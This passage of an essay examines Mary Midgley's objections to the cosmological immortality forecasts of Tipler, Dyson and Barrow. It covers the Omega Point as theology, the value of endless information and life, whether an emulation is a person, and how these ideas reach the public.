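The philosopher and theologian Hans-Dieter Mutschler (1995), in *Frank Tipler's Physical Eschatology*, asked what would happen if humanity decided not to colonise the cosmos. Physicists can calculate the outcome only if that choice doesn't matter. Mutschler found the same confusion of freedom and necessity in Marx's account of history. Midgley had also compared the prophets of superhuman evolution with Marxist writers, and with Matthew's Gospel, in which people act so that a prophecy may be fulfilled.

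### Theology as a branch of physics

By 1994 Tipler was open about his theology. He called theology "a branch of physics" and said physicists could infer the existence of God by calculation, just as they calculate the properties of the electron. Fellow physicists advised him to avoid words like "God" and "Heaven", but he kept them because he thought his technical meanings were roughly the popular ones. In a review of the book, Johnson quotes his reasoning that either theology is "pure nonsense, a subject with no content", or it must ultimately become part of physics.

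Tipler is open about his theology, so the complaint that he disguises it as physics fails, but his openness doesn't show that physics can take the place of theology. Oppy argues in *Colonising the Galaxies* that we should give a new thing an old name only if it resembles the old thing closely enough. The God of Jewish and Christian tradition is a person who creates and sustains the world. The Omega Point is an idealised point on the boundary of space and time, so it can't be a person or do anything.

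Oppy also argues that infinite storage does not amount to omniscience. An omniscient being would also know about worlds that are logically possible but break the laws of physics, and there is no reason to think that the Omega Point would store that information. He calls Tipler's use of religious terms "word play and abuse of language", and considers Tipler an atheist. He adds that little of his criticism applies to Dyson.

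If Oppy is right, Midgley's charge needs adjusting in Tipler's case, because what Tipler presents as physics is speculation with theological names attached, not theology. The names still matter because they let the theory offer the comfort of religion.

Mutschler objected to the calculation itself. Physicists derive only particular cases from general laws, such as the angle at which gravity bends a ray of light. God, if God exists, is what everything else depends on, and so can't be a particular case of anything. Physics also rests on experiment, which can't prove that something exists *necessarily*. He called the theory a scientistic myth that was illogical, grim and meaningless. His example of its meaninglessness was Tipler's promise to raise the dead inside a computer. With no record of who had lived, the computer would have to simulate every possible person, and would produce Mutschler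 even if he had never been born.

The German Protestant theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg was much more sympathetic, to Mutschler's puzzlement. Pannenberg (1995), in *Breaking a Taboo*, praised Tipler for ignoring the supposedly strict separation of physics and theology. Many theologians had quietly dropped the resurrection of the dead, and he thought a physicist who took it seriously should put them to shame. He also warned that the boundaries between disciplines can become an excuse for ignoring that they all study one reality. Midgley had said much the same about the isolation of science.

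Even Pannenberg, Tipler's most distinguished theological ally, said in his Innsbruck lecture *Modern Cosmology* (1997) that physics was approaching theology but had not absorbed it. Tipler argues forward in time to a final state, then identifies that state as the creator of the universe. Pannenberg judged this second step, at least for the time being, "more theology than physics".

### Whether a testable forecast is physics

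Tipler's main defence was that experiments could test his theory, but evidence can also refute a religious forecast. The American preacher William Miller predicted that Christ would return by 1844, which did not happen. Whether a forecast is physics depends partly on how its author reached it and whether other physicists can check the steps. Dyson's forecast meets that standard, though it rests on bold assumptions about life.

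Evidence can count against the physical part of the Omega Point theory, but not the theological part. Astronomers can look for signs that the universe will collapse, and the mass of the Higgs boson turned out to be far from Tipler's prediction. Experiments at Fermilab did confirm the mass he had derived for another particle, the top quark. But no particle's mass could show that the final state of the universe is omniscient, or that the universe exists for the sake of life.

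Birtel warned that people have wrongly dismissed revolutionary ideas as unscientific before. He noted that the Nobel committee honoured Einstein for his work on the photoelectric effect and regarded relativity as metaphysics. This example shows that experts can misjudge a new theory, but it gives no reason to think that they have misjudged the forecasts discussed here.

### The physicists' silence

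Dyson, Barrow and Tipler do not seem to have replied to Midgley in print, but the physicist Silvia Völker responded to one of her later essays. Völker agreed wholeheartedly that being a scientist does not entitle someone to settle questions far outside their discipline, and said that the warning applied to her own comments on philosophy.

Dyson touched on this question in 1998, when he concluded in a review of a book by the physicist and theologian John Polkinghorne that theology is about words while science is about things. A letter to The New York Review of Books objected that nearly all theologians regard God as the only completely real thing there is. Whether or not Dyson's distinction is sound, it is incompatible with Tipler's plan to turn theology into physics.

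Midgley and Dyson had a chance to argue in person in June 2000. The John Templeton Foundation listed both as participants in a London meeting on science fiction and theology, marking the seventieth anniversary of Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men*. Dyson had received the Templeton Prize for Progress in Religion the month before. The programme lists Dyson but not Midgley on the public panel, and it contains no record of what they discussed in private.

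## Whether endless intelligence is worth wanting

Even if intelligence could last for ever, Midgley would have objected to the future that Dyson, Barrow and Tipler offered. She thought they had a narrow idea of what people value, and no discovery about dark energy could answer that complaint.

### Storing everything

At Barrow and Tipler's Omega Point, life will have stored everything it is logically possible to know. Midgley complained in her 1992 article that they never explain why this would be good. Following Aristotle, she wrote that storage is for use, and so it "cannot be the aim of anything, let alone everything". She also compared people who prize economy for its own sake to misers, who save but have nothing to save for.

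Midgley returned to the point in *The Myths We Live By*. She says science becomes interesting when scientists connect and interpret facts. The immense store-cupboard of facts that people sometimes imagine science to be would not, in her view, be very exciting.

Tipler could reply that storing information is a means to thinking, since he wanted memory to grow so that minds would never have to repeat themselves. This reply defends the theory against Midgley's criticism, but not the closing passage of the 1986 book, which presents the infinite store of information as the climax of cosmic history.

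Dyson wanted much more than storage. He hoped that the physical world would prove as inexhaustible as mathematics, where Gödel's theorem shows that any finite set of axioms leaves some meaningful questions unanswered. In his open universe, the number of visible galaxies grows as the square of time, so his creatures would always have something new to look at. Midgley was therefore wrong to say that nothing else would be going on around them, although she would be right about a universe with a cosmological constant, where distant galaxies fade from view.

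She could have made a better objection from Dyson's own figures. He thought immortality hardly worthwhile if it meant erasing all trace of one's origins to make room for new experience. But the memory he proposed grows only as the logarithm of clock time, while in his main example subjective time grows as its fourth root. Each doubling of subjective time therefore adds the same amount of memory. A creature would gain as much permanent memory in its second thousand years of experience as in the two thousand after that. It could keep some record of its origins, but it would forget nearly everything that happened to it. Dyson conceded that such a memory puts "severe constraints" on how fast anyone could add permanent knowledge.

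### Wanting never to die

Midgley thought the talk of information hid the real point, which was to avoid death. She says it is "explicitly held" that life has no meaning for us now unless our species will go on for ever, but she doesn't say who holds this. Dyson doesn't say it in the philosophical lecture that opens his 1979 paper. In any case, the motive wouldn't count against the goal, since people also build hospitals to avoid death.

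Midgley made a fuller case twenty years later in *Death and the Human Animal* (2012), an essay for the magazine *Philosophy Now*. She was writing about "new immortalists" such as Aubrey de Grey, who expect medicine to abolish natural death. An editorial in the same issue, *The Glum Reaper*, contrasted her view with that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who favoured ending ageing. Much of what she says there about endless life also applies to the physicists.

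Midgley retells Karel Čapek's play about Elina Makropoulos, who has lived for three hundred years and needs another dose of a potion to go on living. She struggles to get the recipe, then decides not to use it because she no longer cares enough about anyone or anything. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that any endless human life would become meaningless, not just hers. Midgley agrees, but thinks "boredom" is too casual a word. In her view, an endless life would lack the kind of shape that childhood and old age give to ours. She adds that the pattern that gives a life meaning usually extends beyond that life, to enterprises shared with other people.

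De Grey answered that nobody with a good education gets bored. Bostrom suggested that people might need larger brains to stay interested. In Tipler's heaven, as the London Review of Books' *Anyone for eternity* describes it, the more eager of the resurrected would grow enormously, morally and intellectually, and might eventually develop infinitely complex minds. This partly answers Williams, since a mind that keeps growing may keep finding new interests. But the more the mind changes, the less reason the original person has to look forward to its future.

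Midgley also argued from biology. Amoebas reproduce by dividing, so in a sense the first one is still alive, but it has hardly changed. Individual death began with sexual reproduction, which made variety possible, and she called it "the price of real life". This may explain how creatures like us came to exist, but it doesn't show that we should welcome dying. Midgley herself had criticised biologists for drawing ideals from the course of evolution. Her argument about society is more convincing. If nobody died, people would soon have to stop having children, and there would be no new people.

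That objection applies to Tipler, who promised eternal life to individuals. It hardly applies to Dyson's calculation, which is about a society, because a society could last for ever while its members were born and died. But Dyson did say he would like our descendants to have infinitely long subjective lifetimes.

Williams quoted Aristotle's remark that a long-lasting white thing is no whiter than one that perishes in a day. By the same reasoning, a life doesn't need an endless future to be good. A defender of the physicists can accept this and still want good lives to continue. Midgley's own view that meaning extends beyond one life gives people a reason to hope that what they care about will outlast them, though her view doesn't require it to last for ever.

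### Intelligence among other goods

In her 1987 article Midgley asked why intelligence should take precedence over all other human ideals. The biologist Joshua Lederberg had said that we can't make supermen mainly because we don't know their biochemistry. Midgley asked whether he had in mind a super-Einstein, a super-Buddha, a super-Napoleon or a compromise designed by a committee, and where the superwomen came in. Cleverness is useful, but its value depends on what people do with it, and clever people can be as weak or wicked as stupid ones. Intelligence in the ordinary sense also includes imagination, good sense and decent aims.

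She had given the positive side of this argument in *Beast and Man*, in a line Gustafson quotes: "Why should not our excellence involve our whole nature?"

Barrow and Tipler are open to this criticism because they define life as information processing. Dyson is less open to it, because his list of what a creature near absolute zero would need included equivalents of the hand, the voice and the ear as well as the brain. Yet his formulas count only moments of consciousness, whether miserable or joyful, so showing that subjective time can be infinite doesn't show that any of it would be worth having.

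Midgley was also troubled by what such ideals imply about everyone else. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who shared the hope of higher evolution, worried that most people might seem superfluous to it. He decided that they had not lived in vain if they had tried to climb toward it, because without many climbers perhaps nobody would reach the summit. Midgley asked in what spirit anyone could write that as the epitaph for nearly the whole human race. Tipler had an answer, because he expected the multitudes to be raised from the dead and to reach the summit too.

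Tipler also valued more than intellect. In *The Physics of Immortality*, he wrote that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* would be an evil, beyond the deaths of individuals, "only for a limited value system". He held that our thinking and feeling matter, not "the particular bodily form which clothes the human personality".

### Bodies and computer programs

Midgley would not have accepted that the body is clothing for the mind. In her 2012 essay, she points out that people are curious, hate isolation and care for their children because they belong to a particular species of primate. If we were codfish, she says, none of this would be true. On this view, Tipler can't simply move our feelings into another kind of body, because they are the feelings of a certain kind of animal.

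She also thought his kind of picture was harmful. In a passage from *Science as Salvation* that Gustafson quotes, she says it treats the biosphere as waste matter and the body as "a rather unsatisfactory ship in which the intellect has to sail". She called this contempt for earthly life "disastrous". In her 1992 article, she recommends as a remedy Thomas Aquinas, who developed Aristotle's conviction that soul and body are continuous.

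But someone can believe that a mind could exist in another body without despising this one, just as a musician can love the violin and still think that a tune could be played on another instrument. Tipler's heaven even included bodily pleasures, and he calculated how attractive the resurrected would find their ideal mates. He may have been wrong that a simulated body would be as good as a real one, but he evidently saw some value in having a body.

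Midgley wrote that in Dyson's scheme our descendants become "computer programs" that run on something as simple as cosmic dust. Dyson's paper does mention the dust, but it doesn't describe our descendants as programs, a description that suits Barrow and Tipler much better. Dyson mentioned a sentient computer, an idea he credited to Čapek, and an interstellar cloud as possible future forms of life. His scaling law describes a physical copy of a creature, made quantum state by quantum state, rather than software that could run on any suitable machine. He also argued that digital memory could never be adequate for a form of life that meant to last for ever.

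Like people who think that minds are programs, Dyson assumed that consciousness doesn't need a particular material, though he called this a working hypothesis. He asked whether a copy of his brain made of different materials would think it was him. Midgley could fairly have attacked that assumption, but by calling his creatures programs, she made him sound committed to a more specific theory of the mind than he was.

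### Whether an emulation is a person

Tipler was committed to that theory. He held that a person is a computer program that can pass the Turing test, which for him meant behaving in all respects like a person. His promise of resurrection depends on emulation, a computer's exact simulation of a person, because he believed a thing is identical to every emulation of it.

Tipler imagined a computer simulating a city so precisely that its inhabitants did everything that the people of a real city did. He said that, as far as the simulated people can tell, they exist. They reflect on their own thoughts and test their surroundings just as we do, and nothing they could find out would show them that they were inside a computer.

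Oppy argues in *Colonising the Galaxies* that Tipler confuses a thing with a representation of it. An emulation represents a person as having flesh and blood, but contains no flesh and blood. In the same way, it can represent someone as conscious without anyone in the computer being conscious. When Tipler says "as far as they can tell", he already assumes that the emulation contains someone who can tell.

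Functionalists reply that what makes a state a pain or a belief is what causes it and what it causes in turn. A simulated calculation is still a calculation, even though a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. If thinking is more like calculating than like getting wet, then a perfect emulation of a thinker thinks. The computer's states are also physical, and they cause one another in the same pattern as the states of the person's brain, whether or not anyone outside interprets them.

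Oppy's comparison with flesh and blood doesn't refute this reply, because functionalists deny that consciousness is like flesh and blood. But functionalists haven't shown that the right pattern of causes is enough to produce experience.

Even if functionalism is true, Tipler's promise can comfort people only if the emulation is the person who died and not just someone very like them. *Colonising the Galaxies* raises this problem about robots that function just as people do, which Oppy treats separately from emulations. Future engineers might build many copies of one person, perhaps one for each minute of that person's life, and these copies couldn't all be the same individual. They also probably wouldn't have any causal connection with the dead. A functionalist could accept these objections and conclude that the far future might contain real minds, but that none of them would be ours.

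Dyson's forecast doesn't face either difficulty. His creatures are physical things and not representations, and they only have to be our descendants.

### Salvation now

Midgley's moral objection was that people need help today. "Salvation is needed now", she wrote in *Science as Salvation*, as Gustafson reports. She thought humanists who expect no afterlife had always been better placed to insist on improving this life at once, because if people get only one life, it is all the more scandalous that many spend it in misery.

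In her 1987 article, Midgley makes a similar complaint about plans to breed a superior species. Such a species would come far too late to help with famine, the arms race or the destruction of the biosphere, and the plans might tempt people to leave these problems to the superpeople. Midgley didn't object to an aim just for being distant. Perpetual peace is distant too, but people can start practising it now.

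Thomas Wright, the eighteenth-century astronomer whom Dyson held up as a model, illustrates Midgley's worry. In a passage that Dyson quotes, Wright supposed that the destruction of a world like ours might matter no more to its creator than an ordinary accident does to us. He found this idea cheerful, and thought the stars should reconcile people to "all those little difficulties incident to human nature". Dyson was praising Wright's readiness to mix science with values, and may not have agreed with him about the difficulties.

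Dyson cared about present troubles, but he could be brief about them. The philosopher John Leslie reviewed Dyson's *Imagined Worlds* (1997) in *Doom Sooner or Later*. In the book, Dyson diagnoses the ills of the present and hopes that our descendants will colonise galaxy after galaxy, but he passes over global warming and overpopulation because he had "nothing fresh to say" about them. That is a reasonable excuse for one author, though the book might leave readers thinking more about colonising galaxies than about the climate.

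The natural reply to Midgley is that people can care about both the distant future and present needs. As Leslie notes, humans would first have to survive the next few centuries, so anyone who hopes for descendants among the stars has an extra reason to look after the earth. Dyson's scheme wouldn't divert resources from famine relief either, because the hibernation it calls for needn't begin for a very long time. Dyson thought that even in a closed universe we would have about ten billion years to look for a way out.

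This reply is strong, and Midgley offers no evidence that the physicists' forecasts have diverted money or effort. Her best examples of carelessness are the medical immortalists. De Grey proposed to extend life first and deal with difficulties such as overpopulation as they arose. Robert Ettinger, who promoted freezing the dead for later revival, wasn't worried about having forty billion people to revive, because he thought the planet had ample room. Midgley replied that problems don't come neatly separated. These men seem to have neglected the present, but a hope for the far future needn't have been the cause.

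### How the pictures reach the public

All this matters more if people outside physics absorb these pictures of the future, and Midgley was sure that they do. She wrote that learned reviewers may sniff at the ideas, but journalists pass them on, science fiction writers take them up, and readers remember them. She thought it naive to say that nobody really believes such things, because a picture of the world can influence people's thinking even if they never decide that it is true.

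The first half of this claim is easy to support. Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* spent many weeks near the top of the bestseller lists, according to *Colonising the Galaxies*. Times Higher Education's *Cosmic escapism* reports that a popular book on colonising space borrowed arguments from Tipler and Dyson to show that the universe is empty of other intelligent life, and told its readers that their destiny was to reproduce the earth billions of times. Ideas also moved from fiction into science, since Dyson took his living cloud from Hoyle's novel. Midgley later described such a circuit in *The Myths We Live By*, in which scientists borrow images from everyday life and the images then return to it with a new scientific authority.

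It is much less clear whether the pictures change what people believe. Gustafson thought they filter through popular culture, but observed that Barrow and Dyson were not household names even among theologians. Sales and borrowings are evidence that people met these ideas, but not that they lived by them. Very few people had acted on one related hope. By Midgley's count in 2012, only sixty-seven had had themselves frozen, and at most a thousand more had signed up.

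A review on the Gifford Lectures website, written after Midgley's death, extends her argument to technology. It suggests that society now looks for salvation in tech instead of science, and gives the veneration of Elon Musk as its example.

In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 simulated Midgley's thought on artificial intelligence for the Orange Pill Cycle's *Mary Midgley — On AI*, which carries a note that she neither wrote nor endorsed it. The project's entry on her book *Science as Salvation* likens the Singularity, a predicted moment when technology transforms the human condition, to the Second Coming. The comparison is in her spirit, but a machine's imitation is poor evidence of what she would have said. In *Science as Salvation* itself, Midgley rejected the idea that we should let machines that lack human weaknesses "do our thinking for us".
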